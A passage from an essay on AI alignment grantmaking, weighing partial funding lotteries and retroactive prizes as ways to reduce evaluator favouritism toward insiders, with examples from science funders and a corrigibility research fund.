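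BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants are especially easy to apply for, with a form that takes about 15 minutes and a decision in five days on average. But BlueDot's staff list has only two "Talent Investors" and nobody with a grants title, so the programme could reach many newcomers and still depend on a few people's judgment.

The gap between 91 endorsements and 33 grants also shows that, even with more judges, a fund may find many applicants who seem good enough and have no reliable way to choose among them.

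### Drawing lots above a quality bar

Several science funders handle this difficulty with a partial lottery. Judges reject weak applications, and a random draw decides among those they consider good enough. Some funders first award grants to the strongest applications and draw lots only among the others that judges consider good enough.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. It later reported that awards went to a wider range of institutions and more researchers from ethnic minorities. The change could have come from the lottery itself or from different people applying once they knew about it. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly, to break ties between applications near the funding line.

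Applicants seem to accept lotteries for some kinds of grant. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Of those who responded, 63% favoured the lottery and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant, and 37% opposed them. Fewer than half of those approached responded, and applicants who had won funding were more favourable than the others.

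A lottery doesn't remove bias from the earlier decision about who is good enough. In the worked example, if an unbiased evaluator puts everyone with an expected quality between 0.8 and 1.2 into the draw, about 9.6% of insiders and 3.3% of outsiders qualify. If the evaluator instead adds 0.3 points for insiders, 13.1% of them qualify. The draw then gives everyone in the pool the same chance, including the insiders who got there through favouritism.

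But the draw makes such favouritism much easier to detect. Unlike ordinary records, a lottery's records show exactly who was marginal, and chance decides which of them get money. The fund can compare the insiders who won the draw with the outsiders who won it. In the example, their average quality without the bonus would be almost equal, at 0.98 for insiders and 0.94 for outsiders. With the bonus, the insiders' average would fall to 0.69, and they would visibly do worse. The pool has to be narrow, because a wide one would bring back the problem of people far above the bar.

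A fund can also learn from tracking the applicants who lose the draw. Winners and losers within each group should have been equally good on average beforehand, so a later difference between them shows what the grant achieved. An insider who loses may quickly find money from another funder sympathetic to the field, while an outsider may have to abandon the work. If so, a grant to the outsider could add more even if both would do equally good work with it. A fund can't discover this if it tracks only its grantees.

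The fund would still need many applicants. If grantmaking.ai had drawn 33 winners from its 91 endorsed projects, and half of them were insiders, each group would have had about 16 winners. Detecting a large difference in success rates would take 136 per group, by the earlier calculation, or more than eight such rounds. Comparing how much the grant helped each group would take even larger groups, and the fund would have to persuade applicants who lost to keep reporting on their work.

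A lottery also discards anything evaluators know about who in the pool is best. That loss should be small where reviewers agree as little as those at PLOS ONE did, but it would be larger if insiders can tell a brilliant marginal applicant from a mediocre one. A fund could limit the loss by drawing lots for only a small part of its budget, and should first exclude projects that could do serious harm. No alignment fund appears to have tried this.

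### Paying after the work is done

With retroactive funding, a donor pays for good work after it is finished. The evaluator no longer has to predict whether a stranger will deliver, so references and personal acquaintance should matter less. Yudkowsky wanted funders to keep this kind of payment separate from advance grants.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, a programme of the organisation that runs LessWrong, gives ordinary grants and also pays for existing work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In its first round of grants, it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. For existing work, it paid $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, and it hopes to award more than $60,000 in December, according to Manifund.

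Prizes of this size can't replace a salary. Suppose someone needs $60,000 to live on during a year of research and has a one in five chance of winning a prize at the end. To break even on average, she would need the prize to be $300,000, four times the total the fund has paid in prizes so far. Even then she would need savings for the year and could lose them. Someone with a job at a university or an AI company can take that risk more easily than a beginner with no income.

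An investor could lend the beginner money in return for a share of any prize. The investor would then have to judge her before she starts, and might prefer people from the same community for the same reasons a fund might. Another compromise would be to give small advance grants followed by prizes, if the advance covered enough of her living costs.

Someone must still decide which finished work deserves a prize. Reviewers at PLOS ONE favoured authors close to them even when they had the whole manuscript. If Yudkowsky is right that the field can't recognise progress, finishing a paper won't make its value obvious. Waiting several years could help if later experiments test the idea, but the researcher would also have to wait for her money. Prizes can also reward a reckless project that happened to end well, because the judge sees the result but not the disasters that could have happened. A fund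 could invite judges from rival schools of thought and refuse prizes for work that took unacceptable risks, but it would still rely on someone's judgment.
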